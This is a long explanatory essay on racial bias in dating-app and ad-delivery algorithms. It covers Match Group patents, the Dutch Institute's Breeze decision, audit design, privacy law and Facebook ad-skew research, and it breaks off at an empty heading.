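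The reported jump in likes is more informative than an impression of better men, because likes can be counted. If the woman's photos stayed the same, the label was the only new reason for men to find her more attractive, so more men, or different men, had probably seen her. But filters, ranking and newness could each have caused that, and women who changed the label and saw no difference had little reason to post about it. Switching the label back and forth several times would make coincidence less likely, but each switch would still change the filters and possibly the ranking at the same time.

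Kobbie also quotes a technology commentator, Arthur Goldstuck, who blames the biases of developers who are mostly white and male. Changing the label does not test this explanation, because the same developers built the app whichever label a woman chooses. Hinge is better placed to find the cause. It says that it created the ethnicity preference after requests from minority users and that its staff monitor the effects with quantitative data, but it does not give the results.

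### Williams's case against the apps

In Word In Black's *Will AI Change How Black Women Date* (2024), Apryl Williams argues that the ranking itself could disadvantage Black women. Williams says apps may score a user's photos for attractiveness and compare the user with the most popular members. People often judge those members by a European ideal of beauty, so someone who looks different is likely to get a lower score, which then influences the matches the app offers. Williams hedges most of these steps with "may", "likely" and "might".

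Changing the race label would not change a score based only on photos, so Williams's account could be correct and still not explain what happened on Hinge. Filters could explain everything the women on Hinge saw, even if another app scored faces in the way Williams describes.

Williams has interviewed more than 100 people about online dating, about three quarters of them people of colour. In another University of Michigan study, reported by DatingNews, Jasmine Banks, Mel Monier and Ariana Samuel interviewed 20 Black women. Such interviews are good evidence of what dating apps are like to use, but interviewees cannot see the ranking any better than other users.

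In TIME, Williams cites patents belonging to Match Group, which owns Tinder, Hinge and OkCupid. Williams quotes one patent's statement that "people having similar and/or compatible character traits and values should be matched" and its list of signals, which includes ethnicity. Williams concludes that the algorithms try to connect people who look alike.

The statement about traits and values only weakly supports that conclusion, because it appears in the background section of *Matching process system and method* (2023), a Match Group patent, and concerns character, not appearance. Other passages support Williams better. The patent describes using "facial recognition algorithms to detect ethnicity, hair color, eye color" in the profiles a user has shown interest in. An app that did this could learn a user's racial preferences without asking anyone's race.

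The patent also gives an example of a points system for ordering results, in which a shared ethnicity earns points. These are some of the values:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Candidate's writing scores one point higher for readability than the user's | 33,554,432 |
| Candidate has expressed a preference for the user | 16,777,216 |
| Same smoking preferences | 262,144 |
| Same answer about pets | 65,536 |
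| Same politics | 8,192 |
| Same ethnicity | 1,024 |
| Same answer about romance | 512 |
| Same build | 64 |
| Same hair | 2 |

Every value above zero in the full list is a power of two, so each condition outweighs all the lower ones combined. Ethnicity is worth 1,024 points, and the ten conditions below it total 1,023. But thirteen conditions rank above ethnicity, including the user's view of pets. If two candidates are equal on everything ranked above pets, one of another race who shares that view will rank higher than one of the same race who doesn't. Ethnicity is therefore a tie-breaker in this design, but it could still affect many users, since ties are common when thousands of candidates answer the same multiple-choice questions.

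The patent's method for estimating attractiveness could have a larger effect. It divides the number of times people opened a profile by the number of times the profile appeared in their results. A woman whose profile appeared ten times and was opened five times would score 0.5, and the system would tend to show her to men with similar scores. If viewers pass over Black women because of race, dividing by appearances does not remove that bias, and Black women will get lower scores and see lower-scoring men.

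New profiles have no such record, so the patent describes estimating their scores from those of other profiles that the same people liked. Suppose a new profile has a similarity of 10 to one profile that scores 0.3 and a similarity of 5 to another that scores 0.6. Its estimated score is (10 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.6) ÷ 15 = 0.4. Where users choose partly by race, a new Black member's profile will tend to resemble other Black members' profiles by this measure. She could then get a low score based on theirs after only a few people had judged her.

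### What a patent can prove

A patent shows that its inventors had worked out an idea by the filing date and that someone thought it worth paying to protect, but not that the owner ever used it. The passages on ethnicity describe what a server "may" do in "some embodiments". This wording is normal in patents because applicants want to cover as many variations as they can.

A patent's legal protection comes from its numbered claims, which can be much narrower than its description. An earlier patent from the same family, by Rad and Badeen (2018) for Tinder, has the same title and also mentions ethnicity in its description. But its claims cover only the interface, in which profiles appear as a stack of cards and users swipe right to approve. Mandy Ginsberg, then Match Group's chief executive, told investors that Tinder's patent was valuable because of the swipe and the rule that two people must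 like each other before they can talk, according to Global Dating Insights' *Tinder's Swiping and Matching Model was Patented in 2013*.

The patents' age and ownership complicate the argument further. The family goes back to an application that Carrico, Hoskins and Stone (2013) filed in December 2008, about four years before Tinder existed. Match Group also owns a patent by Diaz, Metzler and Amer-Yahia (2019), *System for determining and optimizing for relevance in match-making systems*, on ranking matches by two-way interest. They presented research on that problem, *Relevance and Ranking in Online Dating Systems*, while working at Yahoo Labs. So a company can own a matching method developed elsewhere. Tinder's *Intellectual Property* page states only that "one or more" of the patents it lists cover the service.

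The patents are therefore good evidence that Match Group's companies have considered using ethnicity to rank people, which makes Williams's suspicion reasonable, but they reveal little about what any of its apps does today.

### Desirability scores, past and present

Tinder once gave its users a hidden "Elo" score, named after the rating system used in chess. Netimperative's *Tinder 'has secret desirability score for users'* (January 2016) summarised a Fast Company report on the score. The score depended on more than how many people swiped right on a profile, but Tinder did not publish the formula.

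In chess ratings, a win counts for more against a stronger opponent. With common settings, a player earns about 29 points for beating someone rated 400 points higher, compared with about 3 for beating someone rated 400 points lower. If Tinder treated a like as a win, a like from a highly rated user would have counted for much more than one from a low-rated user. Any racial bias among the most popular users would then have had a disproportionate influence on everyone's score. It is unknown whether Tinder's version worked this way.

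Tinder says it no longer relies on Elo, but it still adjusts what members see according to how often people like or reject each profile.

McLeod told Fortune that "we don't really have an attractiveness score". According to Ventresca, Hinge combined machine learning with a variation of the Gale–Shapley algorithm, a 1962 method for pairing two groups. In the standard version, each person on one side proposes to their first choice. Each person on the other side keeps the best offer so far and rejects the rest, and those rejected propose to their next choice. The process ends when nobody has a proposal left to make. In the resulting matches, no two people prefer each other to the partners they have.

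This method needs no attractiveness score, but it can sort people as if there were one. If all the men rank the women in the same order and all the women agree about the men, it pairs the top-ranked man with the top-ranked woman, the second with the second, and so on. A group that most users rank low would end up with partners who are also ranked low by most users. McLeod's denial could therefore be accurate even if Black women on Hinge saw less sought-after men. The size of this effect would depend on how much users' tastes agreed and how closely Hinge's variation followed the standard method.

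### Designing an outside audit

An audit is a systematic test of whether a system treats groups differently. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, distinguishes tests that use automated accounts, known as sock puppets, from those that use human participants. According to *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), researchers control exactly what a sock puppet does, but the results may not hold for real users.

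For a dating app, the auditor could create many pairs of accounts with identical photos, text, age and location, then toss a coin to decide which account in each pair is labeled white and which Black. The photos would have to be plausible with either label, and the two accounts should run at different times or in comparable cities so that the app doesn't flag them as duplicates. No account would change its label, and all would be equally new, which would remove one confounding factor in the Hinge test.

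The accounts must also behave alike. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used 120 sock puppets on X, with 30 each in neutral, left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced groups. The researchers excluded interactions because they create feedback loops that make the starting bias hard to isolate. A dating account usually has to accept or reject one profile to reach the next, so the auditor needs a fixed script, such as liking every fourth profile regardless of who is shown. If testers chose freely, the app would learn their preferences, and they might choose differently depending on the account's label.

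To separate ranking from filters, the auditor needs a second set of accounts that view profiles with no race filter. If these viewers see the white-labelled profiles sooner or more often than the Black-labelled ones, their own filters cannot be the reason. The first session is the most useful because other members' likes and skips have not yet affected the ranking. Since the photos are identical, this test can detect only sorting by the race label. Detecting sorting by faces or by similar photos would require another experiment that varied the photos.

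Measuring how users respond requires real people as viewers. They would have to agree to record every test profile they saw, including those they skipped. Suppose the auditor wants to tell a like rate of 29 per cent from one of 21 per cent, the rates in the worked example. The usual standard accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and demands an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that is. The number of views needed in each group is approximately:

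n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.29 × 0.71 + 0.21 × 0.79) ÷ (0.29 − 0.21)² ≈ 455

A slightly stricter version of the formula gives 459, so about 460 views per group would be enough. If the gap were half as large, at 27 against 23 per cent, each group would need about 1,840 views. A user who compares a few dozen likes before and after changing a label has far too little data to detect differences of this size.

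The calculation also assumes that the views are independent, but 460 views of one profile all depend on the same photos and the same place in the ranking. With ten accounts per group, 46 views each and a correlation of 0.05 between views of the same account, the auditor would need 1 + 45 × 0.05 = 3.25 times as many views, or about 1,500 views and 33 accounts per group. Running so many fake accounts would probably break an app's rules and would waste the time of real people looking for a date, which may be one reason such audits are rare.

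Researchers have planted profiles on dating apps. On Tinder in 2016, they used male and female profiles to like nearby users and compared how many matches each received. Another study planted profiles on Bumble in India in 2023. Neither study tested race. Chwe, Williams and Robertson did vary race on Tinder, but they did not know how often the app showed each profile. No race audit of a dating app appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

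## Breeze: a dating app that reported its own algorithm

In 2023, the small Dutch dating app Breeze voluntarily told the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's non-discrimination authority, that its algorithm probably disadvantaged some users because of their ethnicity, and asked what it was allowed to do about it. The Institute's answer is one of the first decisions in Europe to apply ordinary discrimination law to an algorithm, though it clarified the law more than it established what was happening to Breeze's users.

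### How the suspicion arose

Graduates of Delft University of Technology founded Breeze in 2020, and about 30,000 people a month were using it at the time of the case. The app has no chat. When two users like each other, they pay for the match and choose a time and venue for a date. Breeze shows each user only a handful of profiles a day. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that this makes Breeze users more dependent on the algorithm than Tinder users, who can keep rejecting suggestions until better ones appear. The app had no race filter and did not ask users for their ethnicity.

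In a survey, some users told Breeze that their suggestions were not ethnically diverse enough. Breeze also examined its app and concluded that it was probably less likely to show dark-skinned users than light-skinned ones. ("Dark-skinned" is de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius's shorthand for the Institute's category, users "with a dark skin colour or from non-Dutch origin".) Thomas Crul, a data analyst at Breeze, wrote that the company suspected its algorithm of reinforcing human prejudices, according to Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI*.

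The complaints alone are weak evidence, because if a tenth of an app's members are dark-skinned and a user sees five profiles picked at random, all five will be light-skinned 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Breeze relied mainly on reasoning. Most of its users were light-skinned, people looking for a date often prefer their own ethnicity, and the algorithm favoured profiles with a high match probability. Breeze inferred that dark-skinned users had lower match probabilities on average and therefore appeared less often. It could not trace the effect in detail because it did not know exactly how its self-learning algorithm calculated match probabilities.

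The conclusion does not quite follow from these premises, which also hold on the imaginary app from the worked example. There, B profiles lost exposure when the app ranked by general popularity but not when it ranked by personal match probability. So Breeze's conclusion depends on whether its algorithm had learned who suits a particular viewer or mostly who is popular.

De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius interpret Breeze's account as describing popularity bias. They consider this bias plausible because Breeze mentioned no countermeasure, but note that Breeze did not say how strongly the algorithm favoured profiles with high match probabilities. They also cite a European study by Potârcă and Mills, which found that people tend to prefer their own ethnicity and that dark-skinned people more often state a preference for light-skinned partners than for other groups outside their own. These preferences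 appear to partly reflect a shared ranking of groups, in which case even fully personalised lists can leave a minority out.

### What the Institute decided

The Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) is an independent, state-funded body. Individuals can bring complaints to it, and companies can ask it to assess their own conduct. Its decisions resemble court judgments but are only advisory. Breeze asked whether the law allowed it to adapt the algorithm to promote diversity among its users. It also asked how far it could raise dark-skinned users' chances of a match beyond compensating for discrimination, which might look like favouring them.

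The Institute first had to decide whether discrimination law applied. The Dutch Equal Treatment Act bans businesses from discriminating when they give access to goods or services. Signing up to Breeze is free, and users pay only once they have a date. The Institute still counted the app as a service, because it is an economic activity that can earn money and its algorithm plays an active part in bringing people together. The decision leaves users free to choose their dates by ethnicity.

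"Access" was less obvious, since Breeze had not refused anyone an account. The Institute interpreted the word broadly, so that a group has less access to an app if it works sufficiently worse for that group. In 2025 the Institute took a similarly broad view of "service" when it found that Meta's delivery of job advertisements on Facebook indirectly discriminated against women.

The Institute then distinguished direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating people differently because of their ethnicity, and Dutch law allows it only in a few specific cases. In 2023 Breeze's algorithm used profile texts and records of likes. Breeze did not give it users' photos and had no field for ethnicity. The Institute concluded that Breeze did not discriminate directly.

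Indirect discrimination is a neutral-looking practice that particularly disadvantages a protected group and lacks an objective justification. A matching algorithm that uses no data on ethnicity looks neutral. The Institute accepted Breeze's assumptions, concluded that the algorithm showed dark-skinned users less often, and treated this as indirect discrimination. Breeze had not intended the effect, but that made no legal difference.

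Breeze's first question was whether it was allowed to change its algorithm. The Institute held that it was required to do so. Because Breeze had offered no justification for the effect, it had to remove the effect or prevent it in future.

On the second question, the Institute held that such a correction is not positive discrimination. It said the measures would only compensate users for "a threat of subordination" (Global Dating Insights' translation). The app would introduce dark-skinned users as often as everyone else, so they would not gain a privileged position.

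### What the decision left open

The decision contains two standards that can conflict. The Institute held that Breeze discriminates if it shows dark-skinned users comparatively less often. It also held that users may have preferences but Breeze may not amplify them. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that this leaves unclear whether an app may reproduce users' preferences without amplifying them. If the imaginary app showed profiles in proportion to their popularity, a B profile would appear 72 per cent as often as an A profile. This would be lawful if the law forbids only amplification, and unlawful if it requires equal exposure.

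The Institute also had no published measurement. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think light-skinned users probably did match more often, but they say it would take a statistical analysis to show that Breeze put dark-skinned users at a disadvantage in the legal sense. Breeze was asking for advice and had no reason to dispute its own suspicion, so the decision is weak evidence that the gap existed and doesn't show how large it was.

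In a case from the following month, the organisation disputed the claim. A dark-skinned student complained that the Free University in Amsterdam had discriminated against her by using exam-monitoring software that did not properly recognise her face. The Institute had earlier issued an interim decision that such software can cause indirect discrimination if it works less well on dark skin, according to *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report the Institute commissioned. But the university persuaded the Institute that the software had not disadvantaged this student more than light-skinned students.

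The university had submitted a statistical report by one of its own professors as evidence. The Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom argued in its *monthly update on human rights tech november 2023* (2023) that the report did not prove the software fair. The Institute looked only at the student's own case, not at the software in general. A Breeze user who brought a complaint against an unwilling company could face the same difficulty, and the company would also hold all the records of who saw whom.

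The Institute also did not examine whether Breeze could justify the effect. A practice that disadvantages a group is not discrimination in law if it has an objective justification, so a good justification could remove Breeze's duty to correct the algorithm. Breeze would still be allowed to correct it, because the Institute said that Breeze may reduce the effect whether or not it is illegal.

According to De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, such a defence would require a legitimate aim and an algorithm that is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The Court of Justice of the European Union has rejected purely economic aims, but helping users find suitable dates is not purely economic. To show that the algorithm is appropriate, Breeze could demonstrate that it produces more matches than random suggestions do. Necessity is the hardest condition to meet, because Breeze would have to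 show that no feasible alternative achieves the aim with less harm to dark-skinned users and that the remaining harm is proportionate to the benefit. They conclude that Breeze could perhaps have met all three conditions, in which case it did not break the law.

The imaginary app shows why comparing a ranking method with random display is not enough. Its ranking by general popularity produced more matches than random display, so it would count as appropriate. But ranking by personal match probability produced even more without reducing B members' exposure, so a company that knew of this alternative could hardly call popularity ranking necessary. A real company cannot know each user's tastes so precisely, but it can test other methods and record the results.

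Breeze's description of its algorithm as something of a black box would also have hurt its defence. The Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) advises in a factsheet for employers, *Wat is nodig om discriminatie door algoritmes bij werving en selectie te voorkomen?*, that anyone who wants to justify indirect discrimination by an algorithm must be able to explain how the algorithm works. The factsheet is about recruitment, but the legal test has the same structure.

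### When a correction becomes positive action

Breeze had good reason to worry about its second question. Positive action, also called positive discrimination or preferential treatment, means favouring a disadvantaged group to reduce an existing inequality. Dutch law permits it for women and for ethnic or cultural minorities if the measure is reasonably proportionate to its aim, and the Institute enforces that limit. In 2019 Eindhoven University of Technology temporarily reserved all its academic vacancies for women. The Institute rejected the scheme as too broad and approved it only after the university restricted it to disciplines where fewer than 35 per cent of staff were women.

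European case law on quotas is strict too. In the *Kalanke* case, a German employer considered a man and a woman equally qualified and chose the woman under a policy that favoured women where they were under-represented at a pay grade. The Court of Justice ruled against the policy because it gave women automatic priority. In *Marschall*, the Court accepted a similar policy that let the employer choose a man for reasons specific to him.

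Under these rules, a fairness correction could do little more than break ties if courts treated it as a quota, according to *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024). For example, if a hiring model scored a man at 0.92 and a woman at 0.90, an employer might call them equally qualified because their scores differ by less than 0.05, and then choose the woman. Even then, someone would have to consider both candidates' individual circumstances. An app that builds thousands of lists a day could not do that, so a company that feared liability might leave a biased algorithm uncorrected.

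Weerts and colleagues argue that the comparison with quotas is often a mistake, because it assumes that the uncorrected system is neutral. They question whether the data, the model and the rule that turns predictions into decisions are neutral. If one of these causes the disadvantage, fixing it prevents discrimination without giving anyone a preference. They cite the Breeze decision in support, and de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius agree with the general principle.

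The argument about data fits dating less well than hiring. A recruiter's past decisions are a poor measure of who was qualified, so a model that copies them is inaccurate. A like on a dating app is a fairly good measure of whether one person likes another, which is what a dating algorithm is meant to predict. If users choose partly by race, the data may record their preferences correctly. But correcting for likes that are missing because the app rarely showed a profile does make the data more accurate.

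Weerts and colleagues use Breeze to illustrate the argument about models. On their reading, the Institute required Breeze to ensure that its match probabilities are no less accurate for dark-skinned or non-Dutch users than for others. Suppose that two B members on the imaginary app have a true match probability of 0.09, but the algorithm has so little data on B members that it estimates 0.03. This is lower than the 0.04 for an A member and a B member, so the algorithm fills B viewers' lists with A profiles, and each B viewer can expect 0.4 matches instead of 0.9. A better estimate would more than double B viewers' matches and raise the total without favouring either group.

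De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius instead read the decision as being about exposure, which even an accurate algorithm can distribute unequally. For example, if everyone on the imaginary app ranks A profiles above B profiles, accurate personal lists contain only A profiles. The rule that turns predictions into a list causes this exclusion, so the third argument in *The Neutrality Fallacy* applies.

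Weerts and colleagues illustrate that argument with medical appointments. Clinics overbook some slots because some patients don't turn up. If the schedule minimises total cost, patients from groups with more missed appointments end up in the overbooked slots and wait longer, even when the no-show predictions are correct. Samorani and colleagues showed that a clinic could instead minimise the wait of the worst-off group at a similar cost.

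Suppose the imaginary app makes a similar change. It gives up its accurate lists of A profiles and shows every profile equally often, so that each viewer sees on average nine A profiles and one B profile. Matches that begin with viewers on one side fall from 870 to 841, or about 3 per cent. Counting the lists on both sides, a B member's expected matches rise from 0.60 to 1.16, and an A member's fall from 1.87 to 1.74. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that eliminating discrimination justifies a marginal loss of performance, but that a marginal reduction in discrimination probably does not justify a much worse app. By that standard, a loss of 3 per cent seems acceptable. The loss could be larger on a real app, because tastes vary more and random lists discard more of the algorithm's useful information about each person.

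Whether a correction is legal also depends on how it is made. Weerts and colleagues think that courts would probably accept giving a minority more weight in training, since this can improve predictions for the minority without worsening them for anyone else. Adding a fixed bonus to the score of every dark-skinned user would be much riskier, because it changes the result on the basis of ethnicity. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a Dutch guide to fairness testing methods, likewise treats the use of any variable that explicitly refers to a protected group as direct discrimination unless the law makes an exception. A company trying to obey the Institute could therefore replace indirect discrimination with direct discrimination.

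Weerts and colleagues propose going further than current law by imposing a positive duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A company would have to justify what its model predicts, how accurate the model is for each group and how the company acts on the predictions. Under this duty, Breeze would have had to examine its algorithm even if no user had complained.

### What Breeze's algorithm uses now

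Breeze has changed its algorithm since the Institute assessed it. In an explanation last updated on 18 November 2026, Breeze says that it converts a profile's text and photos into a numerical representation. The recommender compares this with the representations of other users and with an average of the profiles that the viewer has accepted before. In 2023, the Institute found that Breeze did not discriminate directly, partly because photos were kept separate from the algorithm. That finding does not automatically apply to the current system, although a numerical representation is still not a variable that explicitly refers to ethnicity.

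Breeze does not say what its representation captures, but comparing profiles with an average can disadvantage a minority even when the viewer has no racial preference. Suppose one number in the representation is 0 for light-skinned people and 1 for dark-skinned people. A viewer sees 90 light-skinned and 10 dark-skinned users and likes 30 per cent of each group, or 27 and 3 people. The average for the liked profiles is then 0.1. A new light-skinned profile is 0.1 away from this average and a new dark-skinned one is 0.9 away, so the dark-skinned person looks like a poor fit only because the app showed the viewer fewer dark-skinned people.

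A well-trained recommender could learn that this number does not help predict the viewer's likes. But if many other users choose by skin colour, the recommender may rely on the number until it has enough data on this viewer.

Using photos could also help minority users. An algorithm that relies on likes has almost no information about a new profile, but one that uses the profile's contents could immediately show a new dark-skinned member to people who have liked similar profiles. Whether this benefit outweighs the risk depends on how Breeze trained the system, and only a test that compares results across racial groups could show whether it does.

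Breeze is more obviously cautious with communities, the groups that members can join in the app. Some relate to a nationality, ethnicity or cultural background. The algorithm does not use a community's name or category, which Breeze says could introduce biases it wants to prevent. It counts how many communities two users share. For a shared community, it also uses the number of members, how often those members have matched with each other, and how often the viewer has liked them compared with profiles in general.

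Leaving out the topic prevents the algorithm from learning a rule about everyone in, say, a community for people with a Surinamese background. Breeze also uses only communities that both people belong to, so membership cannot directly count against someone when the viewer is not a member. But if a viewer who is a member likes 40 per cent of the community's members and 20 per cent of profiles in general, the algorithm can learn that they like members twice as often as profiles in general, whatever the community is about. Breeze acknowledges that this can reflect preferences users have shown, "in either direction".

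The count of shared communities could also be a proxy. For example, two light-skinned users might belong to the same running and music communities, while a third user belongs only to a community for people of a particular background. The first two share two communities with each other and none with the third. If users who share more communities match more often, the third user will rank lower for most viewers, even if the algorithm has no data on what that community is.

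Breeze's treatment of new members is most relevant to the argument it made in 2023. Breeze knows little about new members' tastes, so it mostly shows them profiles that other users generally like. This is ranking by popularity, which Breeze's original argument depended on. Suppose that on the imaginary app, a fifth of viewers in each group are new and see the most popular profiles, while everyone else gets a personal list. An average A profile then gets 10.2 showings and an average B profile gets 8, which is 22 per cent fewer.

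New B members would also start with fewer expected matches (0.4, against 0.9 for new A members), and their first list would contain only A profiles. Some might leave before their lists improved, and the app would at first have no data on how those who stayed respond to other B members. Mixing some randomly chosen profiles into the first lists would reduce both problems but would also mean fewer early matches.

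Popularity matters for established members too. Breeze says it shows people's profiles relatively often if they have high match probabilities with many others. It partly offsets this by guaranteeing to show a user's profile to everyone that user likes, and by sending fewer profiles to users who like a larger share of those they receive. The guarantee helps an overlooked user only if the profiles they receive include people who might like them back. Breeze now uses the same models to choose who sits together at its group dates, so any sorting by race in the rankings could also affect the seating.

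### Photos, text and names as proxies

The claim that a representation carries race is strongest for photos, because they show skin colour. A numerical summary of a photo that is detailed enough to predict attraction is likely to retain some information about skin colour, unless the system learns to ignore it. The Match Group patent on detecting ethnicity with facial recognition shows that the industry has considered extracting such information deliberately. An algorithm could get much the same result without a category for ethnicity by learning which visual patterns go with likes.

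Text can reveal race less visibly. Breeze's inputs include what users write about themselves, their work or study, the languages they speak and the area where they live. Each could be a proxy for race, and deleting the obvious ones may not help. Weerts and colleagues explain that a learning algorithm uses any pattern that improves its predictions, so it will often find the same association through subtler patterns. They cite work on criminal justice data in which a combination of other variables fully captured the link between a protected characteristic and the outcome. Deleting those variables as well could make the predictions worse for everyone.

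In 2024 Sancheti and colleagues changed the names of characters and asked large language models to predict the relationship between them. The models were less likely to predict a romance when a pair included an Asian name than when the names were Black, Hispanic or white, and less likely to predict one between two people of the same gender. The models' internal representations also distinguished the gender of Asian names less clearly. This may explain the racial difference, because a model that mostly predicts romances between a man and a woman will predict fewer of them when the names' genders are unclear.

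If that explanation is right, the racial gap arose because the models failed to recognise gender in some groups' names, without any rule about race. The models would then be less accurate for a minority, a problem that Weerts and colleagues think a company may correct without engaging in positive action. The experiment used models from 2024 and fictional characters. Breeze does not list first names among its inputs or say what kind of model converts the text, so the result shows one way race could enter such a system, not that it enters Breeze's.

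### Measuring a gap without data on ethnicity

Breeze has said it looked for the problem but has not published what it found. In the abstract for an Amsterdam conference talk, *Algorithmic bias is everywhere (especially at Breeze)*, Crul (2024) promised to explain how the company had consulted experts and performed an audit without violating privacy law, but the abstract contains no results. Breeze's November 2026 explanation mentions the step it took on communities but no audit, and it gives no figures for how often the app shows each group. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the suspected gap was real in 2023, or whether it has grown or shrunk since.

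Half of such an audit is easy for Breeze, because it can log every profile it shows and so needs no sample to measure exposure. But it does not have data on the ethnicity of the people in those profiles, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, in principle bans the processing of personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. A company can therefore have a duty to stop disadvantaging an ethnic group but no straightforward way to find out whether it is doing so. Breeze's ranking now uses photos in which skin colour is visible, yet checking whether the ranking treats skin colours equally would require labels that the law makes hard to collect.

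The GDPR allows an exception for people who give explicit consent. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think this is probably not enough, because some users will refuse and the company cannot tell whether those who agree are typical. Suppose light-skinned users average ten showings a week, while the 30 per cent of dark-skinned users who volunteer their ethnicity average nine and the 70 per cent who decline average seven. The company would measure a gap of 10 per cent, but the true average for dark-skinned users is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 7 = 7.6 showings, a gap of 24 per cent.

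A voluntary survey could still be useful. Breeze could compare volunteers with other users on known characteristics such as activity, age and exposure, and adjust for any differences. Some uncertainty would remain, but a large gap among volunteers would be hard to attribute to self-selection alone, and it would be better evidence than the chain of assumptions the Institute had to accept.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act contains an exception that lets developers of "high-risk" AI systems process data on ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Dating apps are not on the Act's list of high-risk systems, so de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded in 2025 that the exception does not help them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to AI systems that are not high-risk, which could include dating apps.

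Data on ethnicity would not settle every question. Weerts argues that no fairness metric can replace a court's weighing of context. With thousands of records, even a difference of a tenth of a percentage point can be statistically significant but too small to matter to anyone. The result also depends on the comparison group. If dark-skinned users make up 10 per cent of Breeze's members and 10 per cent of the profiles it shows, the app appears fair even if poor recommendations have already driven many of them away. A comparison with single people in the cities where Breeze operates might reveal that loss. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that a company with a fixed target may learn to meet it without reducing the harm.

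Some remedies need no data on ethnicity. Breeze could reduce popularity bias for all users, which would also remove whatever part of the racial gap comes from that bias. However, researchers have tested most methods for this on films and news, not on dating. Breeze could also try to attract more dark-skinned members, since part of the disadvantage it described comes from their small number. As an example, De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the app once arranged dates only in bars, which may have put off Muslims who do not drink or do not want to be seen in places associated with alcohol. It now also lets users choose where to meet.

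## Facebook: skewed delivery of housing and job ads, and the correction it agreed to

Breeze suspected a racial gap but had no ethnicity data to measure it. Outside researchers measured one on Facebook by buying ads and working out the race of the people who saw them. Facebook's owner, Meta, later agreed with the US government to estimate its users' race and correct the delivery of housing ads. As a result, there are published figures for both the gap and the remedy, which no dating company has provided.

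### How an ad finds its viewers

An advertiser on Facebook supplies text, a picture, a link, a budget and a description of the people who may see the ad. Most budgets are too small to reach everyone who fits the description, known as the eligible audience, so Facebook's software chooses which of them see the ad. This step is called ad delivery.

When a user scrolls to a space for an ad, every ad for which that user is eligible enters an auction. Most advertisers set only a budget and let the software bid for them. The highest bid does not always win, because Facebook also considers how the user is likely to respond. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, quote Facebook's explanation that the winner is the ad with the highest "total value", which in simplified form is:

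Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose an employer bids $2 for a click, and the software predicts a 3 per cent chance that one user will click and a 2 per cent chance that another will. Ignoring ad quality, the ad is worth 6 cents in the auction for the first user and 4 cents in the auction for the second. If the strongest rival ad is worth 5 cents in both, only the first user sees the job ad.

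Now suppose the software typically predicts a 3 per cent chance of a click for white users and 2 per cent for Black users. Nearly everyone who sees the ad will be white, even though Black users would have clicked two thirds as often. The employer never mentioned race, and the software can make different predictions for the two groups without any record of users' race.

Competition between advertisers can also skew delivery. Ali and colleagues ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. With very low budgets the audience was more than 55 per cent men, and with high budgets less than 45 per cent. This is probably because other advertisers bid more for women, so a low-budget ad loses those auctions. The researchers did not repeat the test for race, but delivery would skew by race in the same way wherever advertisers compete harder for one racial group than for another.

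### Reading race from a map

Facebook tells advertisers the age, gender and region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race, so Ali and colleagues inferred race from region. Facebook lets advertisers upload a list of the people who may see an ad. The researchers built theirs from North Carolina's public voter records, which state each voter's race. It contained 400,000 white voters from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham areas and 400,000 Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and two other areas, so a viewer in Raleigh was presumably white and one in Charlotte was presumably Black. About a tenth of the ads went to people outside all these areas, whom the researchers could not classify.

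A second list swapped the areas. Without it, an ad that appealed to people of any race in Raleigh would have looked like one that appealed to white people.

An uneven audience proves nothing by itself, because more of the Black voters than of the white voters on a list might use Facebook. The researchers therefore ran several ads at once with the same list, budget and bidding strategy, and compared the ads with each other. Only the content and the link differed. These are some of the results, with everyone classed as either Black or white:

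| Ad | Estimated share of viewers who were Black |
|---|---|
| Best country albums | 20% |
| Best albums of any kind | 55% |
| Best hip-hop albums | 87% |
| Jobs in the lumber industry | 28% |
| Jobs as a taxi driver | 75% |
| Cheap houses for sale | 51% |
| Luxury homes to rent | 73% |

Few people would object to the music results, since the software may simply have shown the ads to people who listen to that music. Jobs and housing are different because US law bans discrimination in advertising them. The researchers advertised eleven occupations with five pictures each. The audience for the lumber ads was 90 per cent men and 72 per cent white, and the audience for the supermarket cashier ads was 85 per cent women.

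The racial figures for jobs are less reliable than those for housing. The job ads used a single list, with all the white voters in one set of areas and all the Black voters in the other, so local interest in lumber work could account for part of the difference. The housing ads avoided this problem by running on both the original and the swapped lists, but their pattern is harder to interpret. A generic ad unrelated to housing also reached a mostly Black audience, at about the same level as the ads for luxury rentals. The ads for cheap houses were the exception, reaching more white users than the generic ad did. Ali and colleagues could not say which feature of the ads caused this.

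The researchers found that the skew begins before users react to an ad. They took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98 per cent transparent, so that users saw a blank white square but a computer could still read the image. When all adult US users were eligible to see the ads, the "male" pictures reached audiences that were roughly 60 per cent men and the "female" pictures reached audiences that were about 45 per cent men, whether or not the pictures were visible. Users could not have reacted to the invisible pictures, so the software must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

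This experiment concerned gender, so it is indirect evidence about race. It shows that a picture can act as a proxy before any user has responded, a possibility that the previous sections raised for photos on dating apps but could not confirm. The researchers spent a little over $8,500 on ads for the whole study. They studied only their own ads, so the results cannot show how skewed the average housing or job ad was.

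### Two colleges, one audience

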